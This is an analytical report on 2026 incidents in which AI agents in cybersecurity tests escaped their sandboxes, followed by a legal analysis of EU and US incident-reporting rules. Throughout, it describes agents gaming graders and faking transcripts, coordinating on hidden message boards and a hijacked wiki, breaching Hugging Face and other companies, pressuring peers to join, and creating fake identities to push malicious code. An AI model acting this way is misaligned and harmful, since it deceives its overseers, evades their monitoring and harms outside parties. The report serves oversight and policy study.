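OpenAI's documents differ on the motive. In the technical report, OpenAI says the agents looked for solutions online and tried to find or steal them from Hugging Face. In a blog post from the same day, OpenAI again calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of their reasoning about the grader. Both motives may have been present at different times. On 9 July, for example, one agent searched an outside test system, hoping that an earlier agent had solved its task there.

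The stolen material does not show whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). These datasets would have been useful for either purpose. The agents' reasoning can distinguish the two, and Wijk and colleagues had far more of it than anyone outside OpenAI, so their explanation of the attack as a whole is more convincing.

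The investigators' account still calls for some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. It made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small and obvious tests. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different set of logs. If so, OpenAI should explain the difference, because every account of the motive relies mainly on the transcripts.

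The disagreement matters for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could have focused on keeping answers out of their reach, but that would have done little to stop agents that had already calculated them. Telling the agents how the scoring really worked might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because they could have submitted their flags and stopped, although OpenAI would then have recorded false passes, perhaps without noticing. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was probably necessary for this attack, but it was not a root cause in the full sense, because correcting it would have left them just as willing to cheat.

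Neither motive fully explains the size of the attack. Before it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the others. OpenAI quotes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop a transfer of private data.

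Wijk and colleagues do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before they could submit their answers. Their agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's explanation for that.

### Does OpenAI establish a cause?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It sees habits learned in training as an underlying cause. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely.

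Strong evidence links the board's discussions to impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The share of impossible tasks may be higher than 22%, since Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators put it at 30 to 40%. The figures may differ because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent got its flag, so some tasks counted as solved may have had no legitimate solution.

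The evidence on training is weaker. OpenAI used its monitors to search old training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common. Unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. These trends make the explanation plausible but do not show that a model trained without those rewards would have behaved differently. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data and measure the effect. OpenAI has published no such experiment. It had also locked away the model mainly responsible and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use it, a sensible precaution that ruled out the most direct tests.

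The training explanation accounts well for the earlier events. Agents had improvised channels while working on spreadsheets and scientific tasks, so the behaviour did not require a hacking test. The board's return on 8 July also points to a lasting tendency in the model. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. If agents had the same idea independently within a day, erasing the old messages could not have been enough to stop new boards from appearing.

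OpenAI also suggests that the habit came from training its models to work in teams and carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, models without such training should do it less. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, but OpenAI does not compare those models' training with its own. Its explanation would be more credible if they had comparable team training and would need revising if they did not.

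The closest OpenAI came to an experiment was measuring, after the incident, how often a model attacked outside infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. The bare test conditions therefore probably contributed a great deal to the incident. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, does not name the model it tested, and describes some of these results as preliminary. The model may also still have an underlying tendency to attack outside infrastructure.

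Besides describing fixes, OpenAI's report gives good evidence for several contributing factors and identifies a plausible but unproven root cause in training.

### Missed warnings and planned repairs

The technical report and the blog post contain dozens of measures. These are grouped by type of work, but most can be matched to the cause they address.

| Condition OpenAI identified | Planned or completed measure | Does the measure answer it? |
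|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Graders that assess how an agent completed a task, and penalties for misaligned behaviour | Yes, if the graders recognise new kinds of cheating |
| Impossible tasks and models that rarely gave up | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Partly. OpenAI does not promise to remove unsolvable tasks or limit how long agents work |
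| Agents adopted one another's goals | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Yes, though this training is still in development |
| A shared service gave agents a way out | Removal of Artifactory from the test environment, and two independent layers of network isolation | Yes, including for flaws nobody has found yet |
| Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests | Monitoring of all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if staff can cope with the false alarms |
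| Tests ran without the prompts and controls used in products | Unspecified "prompt" guardrails before OpenAI restarts a model | Unclear. The main plan contains no such measure |
| Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests | Rules on when to escalate, who decides and who may approve a restart | Only in part, because OpenAI has not explained the earlier decisions |

The measures on network isolation are the most convincing, because they are designed to limit the damage when agents break some part of the system. The July repairs had mostly blocked routes OpenAI already knew about.

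The product-style controls are a harder case. Leaving the classifiers on could defeat the purpose of a hacking test. A system prompt telling the model to stay within bounds would not necessarily do so, because the model could still attack the intended target as hard as before. Such a prompt had a large effect in OpenAI's own experiment, so it is odd that the company does not say whether future tests will use one.

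The report describes the missed warnings in detail but says little about why they were missed. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, the day after Artifactory crashed, did not understand the significance of the message board. Yet staff on call had identified it on 27 June, and another team had noticed it in May. OpenAI does not explain why this information failed to reach the leaders, why the staff on call thought the test could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. It says it is still reviewing these processes. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas its blog post says they "should have".

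Each possible reason would need a different fix. If OpenAI had no rule for unexpected behaviour by agents, a new rule might be enough. If staff ignored a rule, or felt pressure to finish the test, another rule could fail in the same way. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would help with hesitant staff, but not much if the people receiving the alert misunderstood what they were seeing, as the leaders apparently did in July.

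### What would have stayed unknown

By the end of July, the public knew that OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, broken into Hugging Face and used a few exposed accounts on other services. OpenAI had reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. OpenAI also said in its 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the breach was a single accident involving an experimental model, and that the flaw had already been found.

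The message board and its return became public at Black Hat in August. The 27 June decision to let the test continue became public only with the technical report. The report also showed that agents had targeted Hugging Face before. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, they used other people's exposed logins to create a repository on the platform and set up a web relay there. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but it belongs to the same pattern of behaviour.

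The breach of OpenAI's own systems was also more serious than the July statements suggested. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of the agents active that day ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, but with different later training. The assurance of 28 July was accurate about Hugging Face, but it did not indicate that a model related to Astra had also broken through OpenAI's controls.

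Without the METR and Redwood investigation and OpenAI's accompanying blog post, people would probably still believe that the agents' motive was to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report mentions that agents tried to tamper with their records, but only the outside investigators reported that some of the faking had worked. Another developer relying on the July statements would have known to update Artifactory, but would have had much less reason to check whether its own agents shared a login, whether its tests contained impossible tasks, or whether its staff had already seen something odd and let the test run on.

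## When a test result becomes a reportable incident

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach before it told the public, and Anthropic did the same with the three breaches it disclosed in July. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, drawing on Reuters, describes these briefings as voluntary. If so, a regulator could not require one next time. In Europe, the duty to report depends on whether the event was a "serious incident" and whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. In California, New York and Illinois, it depends on whether the event meets the definition of a "critical safety incident".

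### The European definition

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
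- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If software misread a scan and a doctor chose the wrong treatment based on that reading, the patient's death would count even though a person made the final decision. But one of the outcomes must happen, so a malfunction that nearly kills someone is not a serious incident.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have complained about. For example, the definition sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property. A disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible, so on a literal reading a six-hour blackout would not qualify unless it also led to one of the other outcomes. But the rights category does not require the breach to be serious, so one unlawful decision about one job applicant might qualify.

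The Commission tried to settle some of these questions in draft guidance, which it opened for consultation on 26 September 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft limits the rights category to breaches that interfere with people's rights significantly and on a large scale, such as a biometric system that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. Hunton, another law firm, reports that the draft counts wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and "unexpected behaviors" as incidents or malfunctions. The last item would cover most of what OpenAI's agents did in July, but a malfunction must also lead to one of the four outcomes to meet the definition (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

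The Commission's guidance is not binding, and it concerns Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Frontier developers report under Article 55 instead. Both articles use the term "serious incident", so a frontier developer can reasonably borrow the Commission's interpretation, but it cannot be sure the AI Office will do the same.

The draft is also poorly suited to incidents involving groups of agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that it assumes one system causes one event. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, many in small ways. They all ran at OpenAI, so it was still clear which company should report. That would have been much less clear if agents from several companies had used the same message board.

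### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches as a category, which the Act's definition does not. Signatories have five days to report such a breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code's examples of a serious breach include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control.

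It is unclear whether a signatory must report a serious breach that has none of the Act's four outcomes. The Code may only set a deadline for incidents that the Act already covers, or signatories may have agreed to report every serious breach, which would require more of them than of a competitor that never signed. The second reading better explains why the Code has a category for serious breaches, because few cyberattacks kill anyone or do irreversible damage to infrastructure. However, a voluntary code cannot add a fifth outcome to the Act's definition.

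### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act if it happens before the model is on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service (MLex, 2026). Zhang Ying (2026), in a legal commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, finds the same limit in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. Providers' duties, including incident reporting, therefore seem to apply only once a model is on the market.

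OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have argued that the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, OpenAI owed the AI Office no report about that model, however much damage it did. Four members of the European Parliament also think that the Act does not cover testing, although they want to change that. One of them, Brando Benifei, was among the Act's main architects, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

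The Commission disagrees, but has explained its position in different ways. In September, it told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Boursorama that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU internal market, such as cyberattacks.

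If internal testing can count as placing a model on the market, the Act could cover the model before anything goes wrong, and the developer would already have to assess its risks and track incidents. If the Act applies only after an escape, as in the official's version, the developer might have no duty to prepare for one but would have to report it as soon as it happened. That version is also harder to support from the text, because an agent that attacks a company has not made itself available to anyone for distribution or use in the ordinary sense.

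The Commission has a better argument in an exception to the exemption, which keeps testing in real-world conditions subject to the Act. OpenAI's agents did act on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to run a trial on Hugging Face's servers. The wording therefore favours the lawyers, although the exception's likely purpose supports the Commission, since an uncontrolled escape can harm outsiders at least as much as a planned trial can.

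Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act's scope because they keep it in-house. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason for the law to cover escapes, but it does not show that the current text covers them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify the exemption soon. He told MLex that assessing incidents case by case does not give companies enough legal certainty.

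OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for every agent in the attack if some ran on a model already on the market. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI named separately from the unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe at the time, the Commission could reach the same result more simply. This argument would not apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models.

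### The American definition

The state laws do not depend on whether a model is on the market. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, and Zhang notes that the Illinois law expressly names development as well as deployment. Their limits lie in what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition:

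- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

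A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three categories require actual harm. The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it injured nobody and was far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze element by element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They work at LawAI, a legal research institute, and wrote the paper in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their long reports.

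**Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions and trying to complete the test with stolen information. They also thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task. An agent that openly breaks a rule has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the public did not know at the time whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

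The August investigation strengthened the case for deception by finding that some agents had faked records or altered their transcripts to satisfy an imagined scorer. But OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The law covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which could include a failed attempt. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had used deception to pass the test and ordinary hacking to escape, since they got out through flaws in Artifactory.

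**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. OpenAI had not designed the test to find out whether a model would deceive its developer or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this element. Under the broader reading in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exception covers the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the words better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". If the exception covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting deception that occurred in a coding or biology test.

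**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that an agent able to carry out cyberattacks alone could do more damage, but point out that the same is true of most improvements in AI. The July attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of an event that kills 50 people. But OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions. The state would still have to show that this conduct increased the risk of harm on a catastrophic scale, and the law does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material.

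A test result is reportable only if it meets every element of the definition at once. A developer may need a long investigation to decide whether a model deceived it or how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information. A developer that is unsure about one element can also use the definition to argue that it doesn't have to file.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Their view does not bind a court, but it makes other developers less likely to report a similar breach.

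### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in Europe?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The first claim is easier to support under the Code than under the Act's definition.

The breach killed nobody, and there is no sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The agents copied private data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, so the interference may not have been on the large scale that the draft guidance requires. The breach is more likely to qualify as "serious harm to property". The agents took control of servers, which Hugging Face then had to secure, and stole credentials that it had to replace. Whether this is enough depends on whether the term includes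 data and the cost of recovery.

Under the Code, the breach was a cyberattack, and almost certainly a serious one, because it gave the agents administrator-level access to several clusters of another company's computers. OpenAI would have met the five-day deadline, because its security staff traced the attack to its agents on 19 July and it informed the Commission before its public announcement on 21 July.

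OpenAI's early notification does not show that it thought the law required one. A company may want to tell a regulator before journalists do, or may report an event while reserving the right to argue later that the Act did not apply. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no infringement, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

If Hugging Face's servers had rejected the malicious dataset, there might have been no serious breach or harm to property, and the law would then not have covered the incident. The model would have been just as dangerous, because the agents would still have left their sandbox, found stolen logins and attempted the same attack.

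### The German wiki

The takeover of a dormant German-language wiki is harder to classify under the definitions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents occupied the site for about two months, made roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. TNW reports that existing monitoring had not detected it, and that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company acknowledged it.

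The episode became public in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay". A report filed when OpenAI's leaders learned of the takeover would have reached the Commission weeks before the public knew. OpenAI would need a good explanation if it waited until the researchers had published their findings.

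It is also unclear why OpenAI filed a report at all. TNW found no evidence that the agents had stolen anything or done measurable harm, so the takeover probably had none of the Act's four outcomes. The wiki's owner may have lost use of the site for a time, but the site was dormant, and the loss would be hard to call serious harm to property. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model, so the research exemption might also apply.

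Taking over someone else's website could be a cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would trigger the five-day deadline. That might depend on how the agents got in. Bypassing a password looks like a breach, but posting 18,000 messages on a page that anyone can edit looks more like spam. In both cases the agents were trying to communicate, which is arguably more worrying than how they got in, because agents that can coordinate on an outside site may escape the monitoring inside their developer's network.

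Calling the wiki takeover misalignment does not exempt it from the reporting rules, because the legal definitions do not mention misalignment. But a company that has a procedure for security incidents and none for misalignment may never check whether the five-day deadline applies to an event it labels misalignment. OpenAI's explanation that it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki takeover as misalignment suggests this risk is real.

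The takeover probably fell below the American threshold too. The agents communicated where OpenAI was not looking, but someone would have to show that they did so to deceive the company, and a message board on an abandoned wiki is weak evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report to the Commission does not settle whether EU law required it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company has good reason to file one even if it doubts that it has to.

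### Danger that stays inside the sandbox

Suppose a model in a sealed sandbox works out how to shut down a hospital's computers. It writes a program to do this and tests it successfully on a simulated hospital, but the program never reaches a real one. The developer has learned that its model could kill people, and other developers might want to check their own models for the same ability.

This is not a serious incident under the AI Act, because none of the four outcomes has happened. If the model is unreleased, the research exemption probably also applies. The Commission official's reply in October would not change that, since the model has neither left the test environment nor affected the EU market. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not obviously cover an attack on a simulated target. Article 55 separately requires providers of marketed models with systemic risk to assess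 and reduce risks, so a developer could not ignore such a result in a model it was already selling, but it would not have to send the AI Office an incident report.

In the three American states, the duty to report would depend on whether the model deceived the developer and whether the test was designed to check for deception. If the model wrote the program openly because the test asked it to, the developer would have nothing to report. If it hid the program from the developer's monitors during an ordinary hacking test, the fourth category might apply, provided that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did the same during a test of whether models deceive their developers, the exception would apply and the developer would not have to report it.

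The exception is sensible because developers that look harder for deception will find more of it, and a duty to report every finding could discourage them from looking. But a dedicated test may produce the strongest evidence of deception, because its designers have tried to rule out innocent explanations. Under the exception, the state would be more likely to hear about deception that a developer came across unexpectedly than about deception it had carefully established.

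Some of OpenAI's disclosures from the autumn show how narrow the deception category is. GPT-6.1 Astra was good at lying to users in internal tests, but the law covers deception of the developer. The agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email never ran them. Unless it was also trying to get around OpenAI's controls, its behavior would fall outside the fourth category, and it caused none of the harm that the other three require. OpenAI could probably have kept both findings to itself without breaking an incident-reporting law.

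Researchers often use a broader definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It also notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The laws mostly require harm. Except under the state laws' deception category, and perhaps the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, developers can decide whether to report a near miss.

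OpenAI had a near miss of its own shortly before the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July, its staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, but no outside company had reported any harm. The Act's definition probably did not cover this. If the Code's category includes a model breaching its developer's own systems, OpenAI had until 9 July to report it, two days before its agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had already restarted its tests and the Commission could not yet enforce these rules. But it would have given someone outside the company a chance to ask whether restarting the tests was safe.

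## Problems that come to light in outside tests

The reporting laws of the European Union and the three American states apply to the company that develops a model. Irregular only tests models, so these laws don't require it to report when a model in one of its tests breaks into a real company. They don't require AISI, the British government's institute, to report either. The developer must report the break-in if it meets the legal definition of an incident, and otherwise nobody has to.

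### When a developer counts as aware

A developer cannot report a failure it has not heard about, and the reporting deadlines allow for this. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The Code of Practice counts from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. But it is unclear when a developer "discovers" a problem that only its tester knows about, or one in a transcript that nobody has read.

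Under European data protection law, a contractor that handles personal data must tell its client about a breach without undue delay, and regulators generally treat the client as aware of the breach once it has been told. The AI laws put no such duty on testers, so a developer's deadline may not start until the tester chooses to tell it about the problem.

It is harder to decide when a developer becomes aware of a problem if nobody has read the transcript that records it. Anthropic had the record of an April breach in its files, unread, until late July. If having the record counted as awareness, a developer could miss a reporting deadline without knowing there was anything to report, but if only reading it counted, a developer could avoid the deadline by never looking. Requiring developers to review transcripts within a set time after each test would prevent both problems.

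Contracts could fill some of these gaps, but developers and commercial testers seldom publish theirs. The public terms tend to protect the developer's information. In 2025, for example, METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's 2026 incidents has more generous terms. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

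Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These testers should seal the sandbox, check that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. The list includes no deadline for reporting a breach to Anthropic and no rule on whether testers may make a breach public.

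### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic ran its tests itself, in environments that Irregular had built. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, it searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

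- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff would install a certain software package, which did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model stole and used.
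- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in this search and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic might not have found this breach if it had not been preparing for an outside investigation. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

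Anthropic told Irregular about the first three breaches on 27 July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified all the relevant labs in late July. The other developers therefore seem to have learned of their own models' breaches because a competitor had searched its records. OpenAI reported its case on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the same week. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack, according to ETV Bharat. Readers can learn from this how serious Meta thought the breach was, but not why it happened.

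Google had the same warning and kept quiet about the breaches for about seven weeks, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's reasons, which were that the breaches had caused no harm and were comparable to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. But a company that runs such a scheme invites the hackers and sets limits, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the three companies had invited Gemini. Google also told the newspaper that it did not consider the breaches misalignment, because the model had stopped each time it realised the system was real.

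### AISI's 122 runs

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, with the developers' misuse classifiers off. It had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

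AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account on 4 August.

Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These figures suggest a real difference between models, but the runs were not independent, because one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and followed them.

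Anthropic identified Mythos 5's attack through PyPI on 24 July, and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began on 25 July. In their accounts, neither organisation mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI in between. If Anthropic had promptly alerted everyone testing Mythos 5, AISI might have restricted internet access before the worst of these actions.

| Case | Who ran the test | Event | Discovery | First public disclosure |
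|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches | Anthropic, in Irregular's environments | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | January | August, by Anthropic | Early September, by Anthropic |
| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Probably late July, through Irregular | Early August, by Meta |
| Google | Irregular | May | Late July, through Irregular | 18 September, by *The Wall Street Journal* |
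| AISI, with Anthropic and OpenAI models | AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July, by AISI | 4 August, by AISI |

Anthropic's and Google's breaches went unnoticed for months, longer than the time between their discovery and public disclosure. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have led anyone to notice them sooner. AISI noticed within three days because it was monitoring its network, although it admits it had no system for monitoring the test itself.

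### What a misconfiguration explains

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all attributed their breaches to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) calls the misconfiguration the root cause of all four Anthropic breaches. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been sealed instead of having an open connection.

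But sealing the connection would not prevent the same behaviour elsewhere. In AISI's test, the internet access was intentional. Mythos 5 used it to attack outsiders, while five other models with the same access did not. The open connection explains how a model could reach real systems, but not why Mythos 5 attacked them.

The word also covers more than one mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company overlooked both the name clash and the open connection. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. An unnamed source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that normally have internet access. A check before each test should catch a wrong setting chosen by an engineer, but if the two companies had different ideas of the right setting, each could check it and find nothing wrong.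 Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, which suggests that disagreement was at least part of the problem.

Some tasks were also impossible or appeared to be. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 lost access to its target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the run continued. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. These obstacles were at most a contributing factor, because other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

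The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the breaches as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. This fairly describes how one contractor's error affected four developers, but it does not account for AISI's results, which did not involve Irregular.

Irregular similarly argues that its best-known case reveals little about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the affected company's security was so poor that most frontier models could have broken in. This is persuasive about capabilities, but whether a model attacks a real company when it has the chance is a separate matter. Irregular says that in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation.

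### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) Its prompts had told Claude that there was no internet access, and Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it found were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

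Anthropic had meanwhile tested the July explanation by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI incident without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence but seldom did so while pursuing the task.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.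 A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior, since correcting most of the mistake barely changed what it did.

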